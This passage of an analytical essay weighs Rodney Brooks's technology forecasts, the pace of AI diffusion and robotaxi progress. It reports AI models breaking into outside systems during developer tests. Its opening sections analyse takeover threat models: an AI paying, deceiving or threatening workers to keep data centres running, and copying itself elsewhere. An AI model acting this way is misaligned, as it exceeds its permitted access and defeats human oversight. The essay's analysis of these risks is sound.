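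A weaker version of his claim may still be true. Some mental work concerns physical things, such as working out from a noise what is wrong with a gearbox, and AI systems may learn this poorly from text. Such gaps could delay general AI. But a system can reason well about objects even if it handles them badly, so the slow progress of robot hands is weak evidence that general AI is far away.

### Taking over without robots

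An AI without a body could still act through computers, or by paying people to do physical work. The break-ins by Claude models needed only network access. Brooks describes how Waymo uses an app called Honk to pay gig workers around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a customer left open. Waymo's staff set up that arrangement, but an AI with access to a bank account could hire people in much the same way, and the workers wouldn't have to know who was paying them or why. Human dictators also rely on other people for physical work, such as running power stations.

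Keeping control would be much harder for an AI. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Power stations need fuel, inspections and repairs, and chip factories need materials and skilled staff. People still do most of the varied physical work in this chain, and they can refuse to. If an AI killed everyone in 2026, it would stop running once an essential part of the chain broke down.

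Russell's own argument strengthens this objection, because a system that plans far enough ahead to keep itself running should also be able to work out that it needs its maintenance crew.

However, needing a maintenance crew gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, not to leave them in charge. Workers who keep the electricity on for a data centre also keep it on for their own families, so a strike would hurt them too. An AI would need the cooperation only of enough people in the right jobs, some of whom it could pay, deceive or threaten. But it would have to keep their cooperation for years while other people tried to stop it, and nobody has shown that an AI could do this. This need also offers no protection from a system that is reckless or whose task will soon be over, because either could do irreversible harm even if it couldn't survive the results.

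An AI might also depend on people only temporarily, because it could direct them to build their robot replacements. Those robots wouldn't all need human-like hands. Brooks expects special-purpose grippers to be useful for many kinds of work, and says suction grippers already pick objects from jumbled piles much better than jointed hands do. Machines like these suit routine production in a factory designed around them. Repairs are harder, because faults vary and are often in awkward places. A technician working inside a machine does something close to Brooks's example of reaching into a bag and recognising an object by feel. An AI could avoid some repairs by replacing whole units, but it would then need more factories to make the replacements.

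A takeover could therefore begin without robots, but to last it would probably need either very capable robots or many cooperative people. Until machines can do the repairs, people can resist an AI by refusing to work, without having to outwit it. How long they keep that power depends partly on how soon robot hands improve, and partly on how fast industry can then build and install the robots.

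## How slowly does new technology spread, and is AI an exception?

New technology usually takes decades to spread through an economy. AI has reached individual users much faster, but it is changing most organisations slowly. The companies that develop it can use it almost immediately, and this exception matters most for the risk of an AI takeover.

### Brooks's four time scales

In his August 2026 essay, Brooks argues that people often make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds.

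The first is research, where a new idea usually needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and some need far longer. McCulloch and Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943. The kind of unit that today's networks use became established in 1960, deep networks overtook conventional image-labelling programs in 2012, and LLMs took another decade. Brooks counts sixty years of research, during which people declared the idea dead many times. Once an idea works, a "gold rush" often follows, with major tweaks every six months or so.

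Hype spreads faster than the technology itself. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later nearly all the AI advertisements he saw on them were for agents. Most hype fades, and Brooks remembers a chinos maker that ran television advertisements about the nanotechnology in its trousers.

Even software, which costs nothing to copy, takes twenty years or more to deploy at scale. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and commercial versions were shipping 15 years later. Work on Linux, a free version, started in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Linux now runs most of the systems behind online services and billions of mobile devices. Hardware takes even longer, and his main example is driverless cars.

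The slowest process is reshaping the economy, which by Brooks's reckoning takes more than fifty years of deployment at scale.

These are rules of thumb from a few examples, and the totals depend on which start and end dates he chooses. Microsoft sold Linux's main rival, so the year it gave in is a late end date. Brooks also has examples of hardware that spread quickly. In his January 2026 review, he admits that he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. It launched 46 times in its first eight years and had reached a total of 582 launches eight years later. He also mentions the V-2 missile, which a government at war adopted without waiting to see how well it worked for others. Germany first used it in September 1944 and fired 3,172 armed V-2s in the eight months before the war ended.

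A more important limit is that the research estimate applies only to new ideas, and by Brooks's own account, LLMs are past that stage. If general AI needs another idea as big as deep learning, his rule suggests a wait of at least ten years, unless someone has already done much of the work. If it needs only more tweaks to LLMs, the rule implies no particular delay. His figures also come from a period when people did all the research.

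### What holds back a technology that works

Brooks says some firms wait to see how new software works for others, and some don't want to change how they do things. One reader of his essay added that the last stage depends on "integration, liability and habit", and a demonstration doesn't test any of these. A hospital with a program that reads scans well may still need to connect it to old patient records, settle who pays when it misses a tumour, and persuade its radiologists to use it.

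The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society the way earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet did, through a long series of steps that people can influence.

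*AI as Normal Technology* divides the development and spread of a technology into four stages, each with its own speed limit. It includes slides from a World Bank talk by Narayanan that give an example of the first three: researchers invent a method such as the LLM, a company turns it into a product such as an AI code editor, and individuals start using it to make simple apps. In the fourth stage, organisations, laws and social norms adapt.

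The last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many people to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay. They also argue that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, because earlier software had already made the easy gains. In law, for example, AI may mostly help each side of a dispute create more work for the other.

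### Where they differ from Brooks

Brooks expects AI's abilities to improve more slowly than enthusiasts think. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities improve rapidly, so AI's recent success in mathematics weakens Brooks's case much more than theirs. Unlike Brooks, who has put dates on his predictions, they decline to say what particular future years will look like.

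Brooks uses slow deployment to argue directly against the fear of takeover, in the last of his seven deadly sins. Narayanan and Kapoor instead use slow diffusion to predict AI's effects on jobs and the economy. For safety, they rely mainly on the claim that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are not quite right, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They acknowledge that a reader can accept their economics and reject that claim.

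They are right to separate the two, but the claim about control looks weaker after 2026. A single ordinary configuration mistake let Claude break into outside systems, and preventing every such mistake is hard.

### A billion users and falling prices

The number of people using AI is the best evidence that it is an exception. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) date the start of commercial LLMs to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. From that date, Brooks's twenty-year rule would put mass adoption in about 2041, but more than a billion people already use AI.

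Brooks could reply that he was describing how long businesses take to rebuild their work around new software. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction more clearly when they write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 11% of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12% did in 2024.

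The ChatGPT example also shows that this kind of friction can disappear quickly if a supplier changes a default setting. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT switch automatically to a reasoning model where one would help. Use of those models rose dramatically, and users didn't have to learn anything.

Falling prices are the other reason to expect faster adoption. Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They found that this is four times as fast as the fall for DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as for electricity in the century up to 1973. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

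The prices customers pay have fallen much less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 advertised prices for 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they fell by about 52% a year (0.73 log points). The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write much more text for each task. The two studies are compatible because Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach an old standard, while many buyers want the newest model for harder work.

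Even a 13-fold fall in price removes only one obstacle to adoption. A hospital that is worried about being sued won't start using AI just because a question now costs a fraction of a cent instead of 30 cents. Cheap AI matters more to someone who wants to run a huge number of copies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

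So far, the economy looks fairly ordinary. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson noted that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable to automation. That September, Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* These observations fit the friction argument, but they would also fit the early years of a much faster change.

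### Faster scientists, longer queues

Science is a better test because scientists have adopted AI more eagerly than most other workers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The bottleneck had moved to physical experiments and checking results.

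The arithmetic behind this is simple. If AI makes a share *p* of a project *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose reading, coding and writing take 40% of a biologist's time and AI does them ten times as fast. The project then finishes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would finish only 1.7 times as fast, because somebody would still have to grow the cells.

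The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, which may be wrong, and Google has an interest in reporting large time savings, though not in reporting the backlog. A growing backlog supports the claim that speeding up one stage will speed up the whole process by much less. It doesn't show that AI has failed to help scientists, because it is also a sign that they are producing ideas faster.

### AI companies as their own customers

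AI research has fewer of these delays. Its experiments mostly run on computers, so a laboratory doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, although it does have to wait for chips. The laboratory's staff can also start using a new model immediately, since they understand the technology and don't have to persuade an outside customer. According to Stewart, OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that internal use of AI is already having a large effect.

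The friction argument is weakest for risks that arise inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." Yet Claude's break-ins happened during its developer's tests, and METR's warning about rogue deployments concerned agents working inside AI companies. Defenders could count internal use as deployment, which would make the statement true. But internal use can begin at once, so people would no longer have much time to prepare.

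Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the underlying disagreement by comparing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress that appeared two weeks earlier. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to depend on experience with real users. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) is closer to the *AI 2027* view, writing in *Import AI 458* that people might soon build a system able to develop its own successor. His company would benefit if investors believed him, but METR's measurements give the idea some independent support.

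Each side is probably right about different abilities. A laboratory can check a proof or test a program in-house, so AI could improve at mathematics and software very quickly in isolation. But it can't learn in isolation how a particular power station behaves in a cold winter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an AI that improves itself would run into such outside limits and would not become superintelligent. Their argument is reasonable for running an economy, but much less convincing for hacking or AI research, where most of the necessary feedback comes from computers.

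They have become somewhat more open to this possibility. In 2025 they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement and the pace of diffusion.

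### Harm from a few systems

AI can cause some harms with hardly any adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company has to change its procedures before AI makes it more productive, but an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

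Slow adoption can also help attackers, because defending a country against AI-assisted hacking means updating the computers of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are slow to change. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest heavily in this kind of resilience, and admit that the US government has a poor record of doing so. They point out that automated programs have found software vulnerabilities on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited because they could run the same programs on their own systems first. But they accept that attackers had the advantage for a while in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

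Biological attacks are harder to carry out quickly because, even if AI supplies information, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can also screen orders for synthetic DNA.

### What slow adoption still rules out

Friction makes some scenarios very unlikely. An AI system that became superintelligent next month could not be running the world's farms, mines and chip factories by the end of the year, because people would first have to build and install the machines. Until then, it would need people to maintain it. Forecasts that most jobs will vanish within a year or two of a laboratory breakthrough deserve similar scepticism.

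Slow adoption does not rule out a company losing control of its own models, or a system copying itself to other data centres, since neither requires anyone to install new equipment. It also doesn't prevent a slow takeover, in which organisations could hand so many decisions to AI over twenty or fifty years that people can no longer run things without it. The habits and long-lived equipment that delay a technology's arrival also make it hard to remove. If air traffic controllers can't easily replace a mid-twentieth-century system, their successors may find it just as hard to replace an AI system they no longer trust.

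## How does the scorecard work, and is it a fair test?

Brooks keeps the scorecard honestly, but it is a lenient test. Most of its entries can be wrong only if something happens sooner than he expected, and he decides for himself whether it has happened. He has done less well on a smaller, harder group of entries, in which he predicted that something would happen by a stated year.

### The rules of 2018

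The list grew out of Brooks's view that technology spreads slowly. In his post of 1 January 2018, he explained that he dated each event by asking how much of the engineering already existed. If nobody had shown a thing working in a laboratory, he considered it very far off, and a prototype brought it only a little closer. If companies already sold versions of it and needed only gradual improvements, it might happen before too long. By this standard, electric cars and reusable rockets were easy, while flying cars and the hyperloop (a proposed system of passenger capsules travelling through long tubes) were hard.

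He also tested his rules of thumb on a case he could check, the replacement of the internet's old addressing system with one that engineers had defined by 1996. Using those rules, he would have predicted universal adoption by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 the new system carried roughly 2% to 20% of traffic, depending on the type.

He sorted his forecasts into three tables, one for cars (self-driving, electric and flying), one for robotics and AI, and one for spaceflight. Each event has at least one date, nearly always with one of these marks:

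- NET ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before the stated year.
- BY means that it will have happened by the end of the stated year.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 2050.

Brooks gave some events both a NET and a BY date. For instance, he expected a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031.

Each January Brooks copied out the tables, added comments and coloured the dates he could settle. He defined the colours in the first review (Brooks, 2019). Green means accurate, red means he was too pessimistic because the event came sooner than he had said it could, and blue means he was too optimistic because the event had not come by the year he gave. By the fifth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), he had 14 green forecasts, one red and his first blue.

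He used a paler blue to mark NET ("no earlier than") forecasts that were technically right, but whose predicted events still hadn't happened years later. He first used it in January 2022, for freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars. He had said they would not appear before 2021, and by then nobody seemed to be working on them.

### How the rules changed

In January 2025, Brooks added a mark called "hemming and hawing" for events that appear to have happened but not, he says, in the form companies had promised. Because Waymo's cars can call on remote staff, he applied it to his forecast that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that lets riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He never specified how the mark affects his score, though he wrote in 2026 that he wants to claim he was accurate in such cases.

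Brooks made a bigger change in July 2026, when he settled seven forecasts before their dates and announced that future reviews would omit the long tables (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). That left 19 forecasts open, five of them NIML. He had already marked the sixth NIML forecast, about regular hyperloop service, as correct when the last hyperloop company went out of business.

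Six of the seven early calls were NET forecasts that he marked as right. A NET forecast can fail at any time before its date, so he marked these right while they could still fail. In practice the risk was small. One of the six was that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. Three of the six come due on 1 January 2027 and the other three a year later.

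Future reviews will cover the remaining dated forecasts as they come due, and five broader ones he made in March 2025 about the following decade. Some of these will be hard to mark. For example, he expects several candidates for new kinds of neural computation but no clear winner by 2036, which would fit almost any outcome except a clear success.

### The count

The three tables have 43 rows, but some rows contain several dated claims. If each mark with its year counts as one forecast, there are 36 NETs, 10 BYs, 6 NIMLs and one forecast with a year but no mark. The table below follows Brooks's own verdicts and includes his early calls. A NET forecast counts as held if, by his account, the event did not happen before the stated year, whatever colour he gave the forecast. The "hemming and hawing" forecast counts as not held.

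| | NET | BY |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made | 36 | 10 |
| Still open | 12 | 2 |
| Settled | 24 | 8 |
| Held | 22 | 6 |
| Hit rate | 92% | 75% |

The two NET forecasts that did not hold were about taxis and venture capitalists. Venture capitalists realised sooner than Brooks expected that a start-up needed more than deep learning. The unmarked forecast was that a conversational agent with a long memory would be in use in 2025. Brooks conceded in January 2026 that he had been too optimistic.

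The BY score depends on some generous marking. One of the six predictions counted as successes was that academics would start to grumble about the limits of deep learning by 2017. He published it the day after 2017 ended, and noted then that the grumbling was already happening.

Another prediction was that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Brooks (2021) counted this as met in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* because outlets such as The Economist had accepted that deep learning was oversold, which is a much milder claim than that its era was over.

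A third forecast was that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022, Brooks wrote that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if the next big thing turned out to be a derivative of deep learning. He later marked the forecast right because of LLMs, which are deep-learning systems. In his defence, he had told a reader in 2018 that he expected AI to get a new "poster child", not deep learning to go away, and LLMs fit the "poster child" description well.

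A strict judge could exclude the forecast for 2017, count the one about the popular press as a miss, and leave the one about the "next big thing" undecided until the end of 2027. Brooks would then have three hits out of six.

### Why "no earlier than" is an easy bet

A forecaster can make a NET forecast safer by choosing a later year. Someone who wrote "NET 2100" for every item on the list would be wrong only about those that happened before then, and most ambitious technologies arrive late. On the 24 settled NETs, someone who had said "not yet" every time would have got the same 22 right as Brooks.

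A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is still informative when others promise an earlier date. SpaceX said in 2017 that it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, while Brooks said NET 2026, and he was right. But we can't tell from this one result whether he judged the engineering well or just distrusted promises in general.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, illustrates the problem. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brooks gave no probabilities, so suppose that "NET 2026" meant he saw a 10% chance of cargo landing before 2026. None did, so his score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Someone who trusted SpaceX and gave the landing an 80% chance scores 0.64. Someone who always says "not yet" with complete certainty scores 0, the best possible score.

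If the cargo had landed in time, Brooks would have scored 0.81 and the person who always says "not yet" would have scored 1. The caution in Brooks's assumed 10% gives him the better score only when something on the list happens early.

The next table gives the average scores if every settled forecast is assigned 90% confidence. Because the verdict on the taxi forecast is disputed, the table shows the NET result with that forecast counted as right and with it counted as wrong.

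| Settled forecasts | Brooks, if 90% sure | Always "not yet" | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 NETs, taxi forecast wrong | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 24 NETs, taxi forecast right | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| 8 BYs | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

On the NET forecasts, Brooks is nearly tied with someone who always says "not yet", and who is ahead depends on how one disputed forecast is judged. Brooks does clearly better on the BY forecasts, because six of the eight events happened, by his own marking. So his forecasts reflect more than blanket doubt about progress. But he only narrowly beats someone who answers 50% to everything, and eight forecasts are too few to show much about his skill.

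### Criticisms of the method

The most obvious objection is that Brooks grades his own predictions. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of one of his reviews, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), wrote that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on an independent forecasting platform.

Good Judgment Open, one such site, ran a question about the end of 2025 titled *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One*. The site offered five fixed ranges and specified which official definition of a metropolitan area it would use. The 24 forecasters finished with 83% on "6 or 7", the correct answer, and the site ranked them by Brier score. Brooks counted five cities for the same date. Both figures can be right under different definitions, so it helps to settle the definition first.

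Brooks wrote in January 2022 that after 45 years in the field he was probably biased, and he wondered in one comment whether he was guilty of confirmation bias. He hasn't solved this problem, but his main safeguard is that he publishes the wording and dates of his predictions, so anyone can grade them again.

That safeguard has one small flaw. In January 2026 he wrote that he had not changed the forecasts' text, their dates or his original comments since 2018. But the original post and the 2019 and 2021 reviews say that the first, restricted driverless taxi service would come no earlier than 2022, while the tables from January 2022 onwards say 2021. This looks like a copying error, since by his reading the forecast is correct with either year, but an outside platform would have prevented it.

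He also chose which events to forecast. In 2018 he nearly forecast when Bitcoin, then trading at over $12,000, would fall to $200, but he left it out because he had no expertise in the subject. That was sensible, but it shows how a bad forecast can stay out of the record.

Brooks's choices favoured robots over software. The AI table doesn't forecast any achievement in mathematics, programming or games. In 2019, after a program from Google's DeepMind beat a professional at StarCraft, a reader asked why the table left out landmark video games. Brooks replied that game playing meant "diddly-squat for the advancement of AI". He may have been right about games, but because the table also left out mathematics, AI's later success there couldn't count against his forecasts.

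The list also includes some easy forecasts. In 2022, Brooks himself asked whether he deserved credit for saying that reserved lanes and self-parking garages would take a while, given that nobody was working on them.

Some of his predictions are not in the tables. In January 2023 he added five without dates, including that existing cryptocurrencies would "lose their remaining value" and that LLMs "may find a niche". The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his warning a year later that an AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". Almost three years later, that winter has not come. He had hedged the warning with "may", and it does not affect his score.

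Brooks has no real answer to the complaint that he gave no probabilities. Without them, a reader can't tell his near-certainties from his guesses, except from a few comments such as the "(I hope!)" he wrote beside his forecast of dexterous robot hands by 2040. His 2018 post does contain a percentage, an estimate that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level ability, but he said he had made it up.

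The most serious criticism is that he can interpret his definitions after the event. He expected this argument in 2018, when he predicted that people would claim things on his list had already happened. He tried to be precise, though he thought complete precision was almost impossible. He defined a flying car carefully, for example. It had to be able to go anywhere an ordinary car can, and someone in office clothes with a few hours' training had to be able to take it about 100 miles without filing a flight plan. So he is entitled not to count today's electric multi-rotor aircraft, which have no wheels and can't move along the ground.

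He also said at the outset that his driverless-car milestones referred to viable businesses, not demonstrations. Stating this in advance was fair, but the condition made those NET forecasts even harder to prove wrong, because a new service can run for years before it makes money.

In other cases he added conditions later. In 2018 he forecast that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any US home. Reviewing this in January 2026, he excluded small four-legged robots, partly on the grounds that they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful besides move around. The 2018 wording did not require the robot to be safe around children or to do other useful tasks.

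He has also been inconsistent about remote staff. In July 2026 he agreed to count taxi services that use them as driverless when judging his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. That was generous, because it made the forecast easier to get wrong. But the same rule would probably turn his 2032 taxi forecast from "hemming and hawing" into a plain miss.

Even so, few pundits make it this easy for critics to check their forecasts. Brooks attached years to his claims, left the original post online and came back to it every January. He also admits errors. He called the forecast about venture capitalists "stupid of me" and put it down to frustration. When some people blamed the pandemic for missed predictions in 2020, he rejected that excuse because he had accused other forecasters of underestimating the unexpected. He applied the same standard in 2026.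 He had expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by then, but Blue Origin paused its flights to work on landing people on the Moon. Brooks wrote that he had been too optimistic.

### A check from spaceflight

Spaceflight is a useful check because it is harder to dispute whether a rocket carried people into orbit. All six of the NET forecasts that Brooks has settled on spaceflight held, but only two of the four BY forecasts did. Virgin Galactic flew its test pilots in December 2018, just within his deadline, and SpaceX put astronauts into orbit in May 2020, a year ahead of his deadline for that. He expected a second US company to do so by 2022, but Boeing did not launch a crew until June 2024. The other missed forecast was for weekly tourist flights.

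A NET forecast can succeed even if its date is far too early, as his Mars forecasts show. In 2018 he wrote that people would not be on Mars, using cargo sent ahead of them, until 2032 at the earliest, and that there would be no permanent colony before 2036. He now calls both dates "wildly optimistic" but expects to eventually record them as "not wrong".

Brooks's colours show only whether he was right about the events he thought to list. He did not foresee the rapid growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9, but this doesn't affect his score because he made no forecast about how often the rocket would fly. His reasoning was in the right direction, since he had put reusable rockets among the easy technologies in 2018.

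## How have the self-driving car forecasts fared?

Brooks was right that driverless taxis would spread slowly, and right to disbelieve the executives who said in 2017 that the taxis were nearly here. But on an ordinary reading of his words, he was wrong by at least eight years about when a driverless taxi would first carry people between places they chose in a big American city. He hasn't recorded that as a mistake, because people sometimes help the cars remotely.

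The table shows his main forecasts. NET means "no earlier than". On the plain reading, a taxi is driverless if it carries no company employee and steers and brakes itself, even if a person sometimes advises it remotely.

| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with marked stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Right | Wrong if greater Phoenix counts as a major city |
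| Such services in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | NET 2025 | Right | Right |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Right (called early) | Very likely right |
| A driverless taxi service in a major city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Wrong by at least eight years |
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Right, but too optimistic | Right |
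| A reserved lane where the cars communicate and drive fast and close together | NET 2024 | Right | Right |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to parking and human drivers | NET 2027, BY 2031 | NET right (called early); BY "in grave danger" | NET very likely right; BY still open |

### From a suburb to half a million rides a week

Waymo began inside Google in January 2009. In 2019 it started running driverless taxis for a restricted group of customers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and on 8 October 2020 it opened the service to the public. Brooks was unimpressed because the cars still had "remote overseers", Waymo would not say whether each overseer monitored more than one car, and the company's target for the end of the year was only 100 rides a week. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) marked his forecast of a first restricted service as correct because it still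 hadn't happened "in any meaningful way".

The small number of rides is a weak defence of Brooks's forecast, since the forecast was about the first such service and he had expected it to be restricted. A better defence is that Chandler isn't a major city. But it is part of greater Phoenix, and if that is enough, the forecast was wrong, whether its date was 2021 or, as in his original post, 2022.

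By 2023, General Motors' Cruise was competing with Waymo in San Francisco. Both sold rides around the clock to people from a waiting list. Brooks took almost forty rides with Cruise and briefly feared for his life on the last one (Brooks, 2024). In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over them, then dragged them twenty feet as it tried to pull off the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars, and Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, stepped down. GM closed the taxi programme in December 2024 after spending $10 billion on it.

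Waymo told customers that it had provided 4 million rides in 2024, or about 77,000 a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was providing more than half a million rides a week.

At the end of 2025 Waymo operated in five US cities and had promised to add five more in 2026. When Brooks revised his list in July 2026, he still expected a total of ten. But Waymo had already announced on 8 July that it would soon run cars without human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities in September. For November, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) gives 15, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations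 of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives the company's own figure of 13 operating areas. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a city, since Waymo's Bay Area service covers both San Francisco and San Jose.

When Waymo enters a new city, it usually starts with a waiting list. It began carrying passengers in Dallas in February 2026 and let anyone there use the app from August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In October it did the same in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

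No other American company is close. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026 its rides were free, but people had to apply for them, and in July Brooks still described the San Francisco service as not really available to the public. Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Elon Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but in November he said it would double, which would have made 60. Brooks does not count a service with an employee in the front seat as driverless, and the plain reading excludes it too.

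### Safer on average, but off the freeways

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that the promise of safer driving was "not holding up with real data". He quoted an industry estimate that all the companies together had logged 70 million miles, which was too few for broad conclusions. Waymo alone had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. According to its own analysis of those miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse.

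These are the company's figures, but the differences are large, and Brooks's remark now looks out of date. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and the cars keep changing, so data from older miles may not apply very well to today's taxis.

The mileage is also too low for a reliable comparison of death rates. According to figures in Brooks's reviews, Americans drive almost 9 billion miles a day and about 35,000 of them die on the roads each year, or roughly one death per 94 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

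A good average can also hide a recurring fault. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. Nobody was hurt, and rides on city streets continued.

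It was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had also stopped freeway rides after similar incidents in May, issued a recall (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*), and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The correction evidently didn't work. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two more recalls in November, covering all 4,488 cars. One is for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other is for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. One of the two still had no fix at the end of the month.

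Brooks wrote in January 2021 that unusual situations, and even some fairly common ones, had delayed driverless cars. Roadworks, which are fairly common, still kept the leading company off the freeway nearly six years later, after hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### What the people in the office do

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road constantly. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, and a person must take over when the system signals. At level 4 nobody needs to take over, but the car may work only in certain areas or weather. Level 5 has no such limits, and no company claims to have reached it.

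Brooks says that in 2018 everyone took "self-driving" to mean at least level 4, and that a taxi which calls on remote staff is "somewhat less than that". Whether the taxi falls short depends on whether advising the car counts as taking over. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels, allows remote advice at level 4 as long as the car still does all the driving.

Brooks himself says the assistants give the cars instructions, such as to move into the next lane and go around a parked truck, but don't steer, brake or accelerate. He thinks he saw this happen in November 2025, when a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck on the steep street outside his house. A long pallet was sticking out of the truck, so he stood in the car's way. Eventually the car turned partly uphill, stopped for a few seconds, and drove off in the direction it now faced. He inferred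 that somebody in an office had clicked on a spot in the road.

How often this happens is uncertain. Brooks put it at once every one to two miles in January 2025 and once every few miles a year later, and noted that the companies don't advertise the figure. The evidence for Cruise is better. In November 2023, two people familiar with its operations told the New York Times that workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt replied that this was how often the cars opened a request, and that the car often solved the problem before anyone looked. He said the cars had remote help for 2–4% of their driving time.

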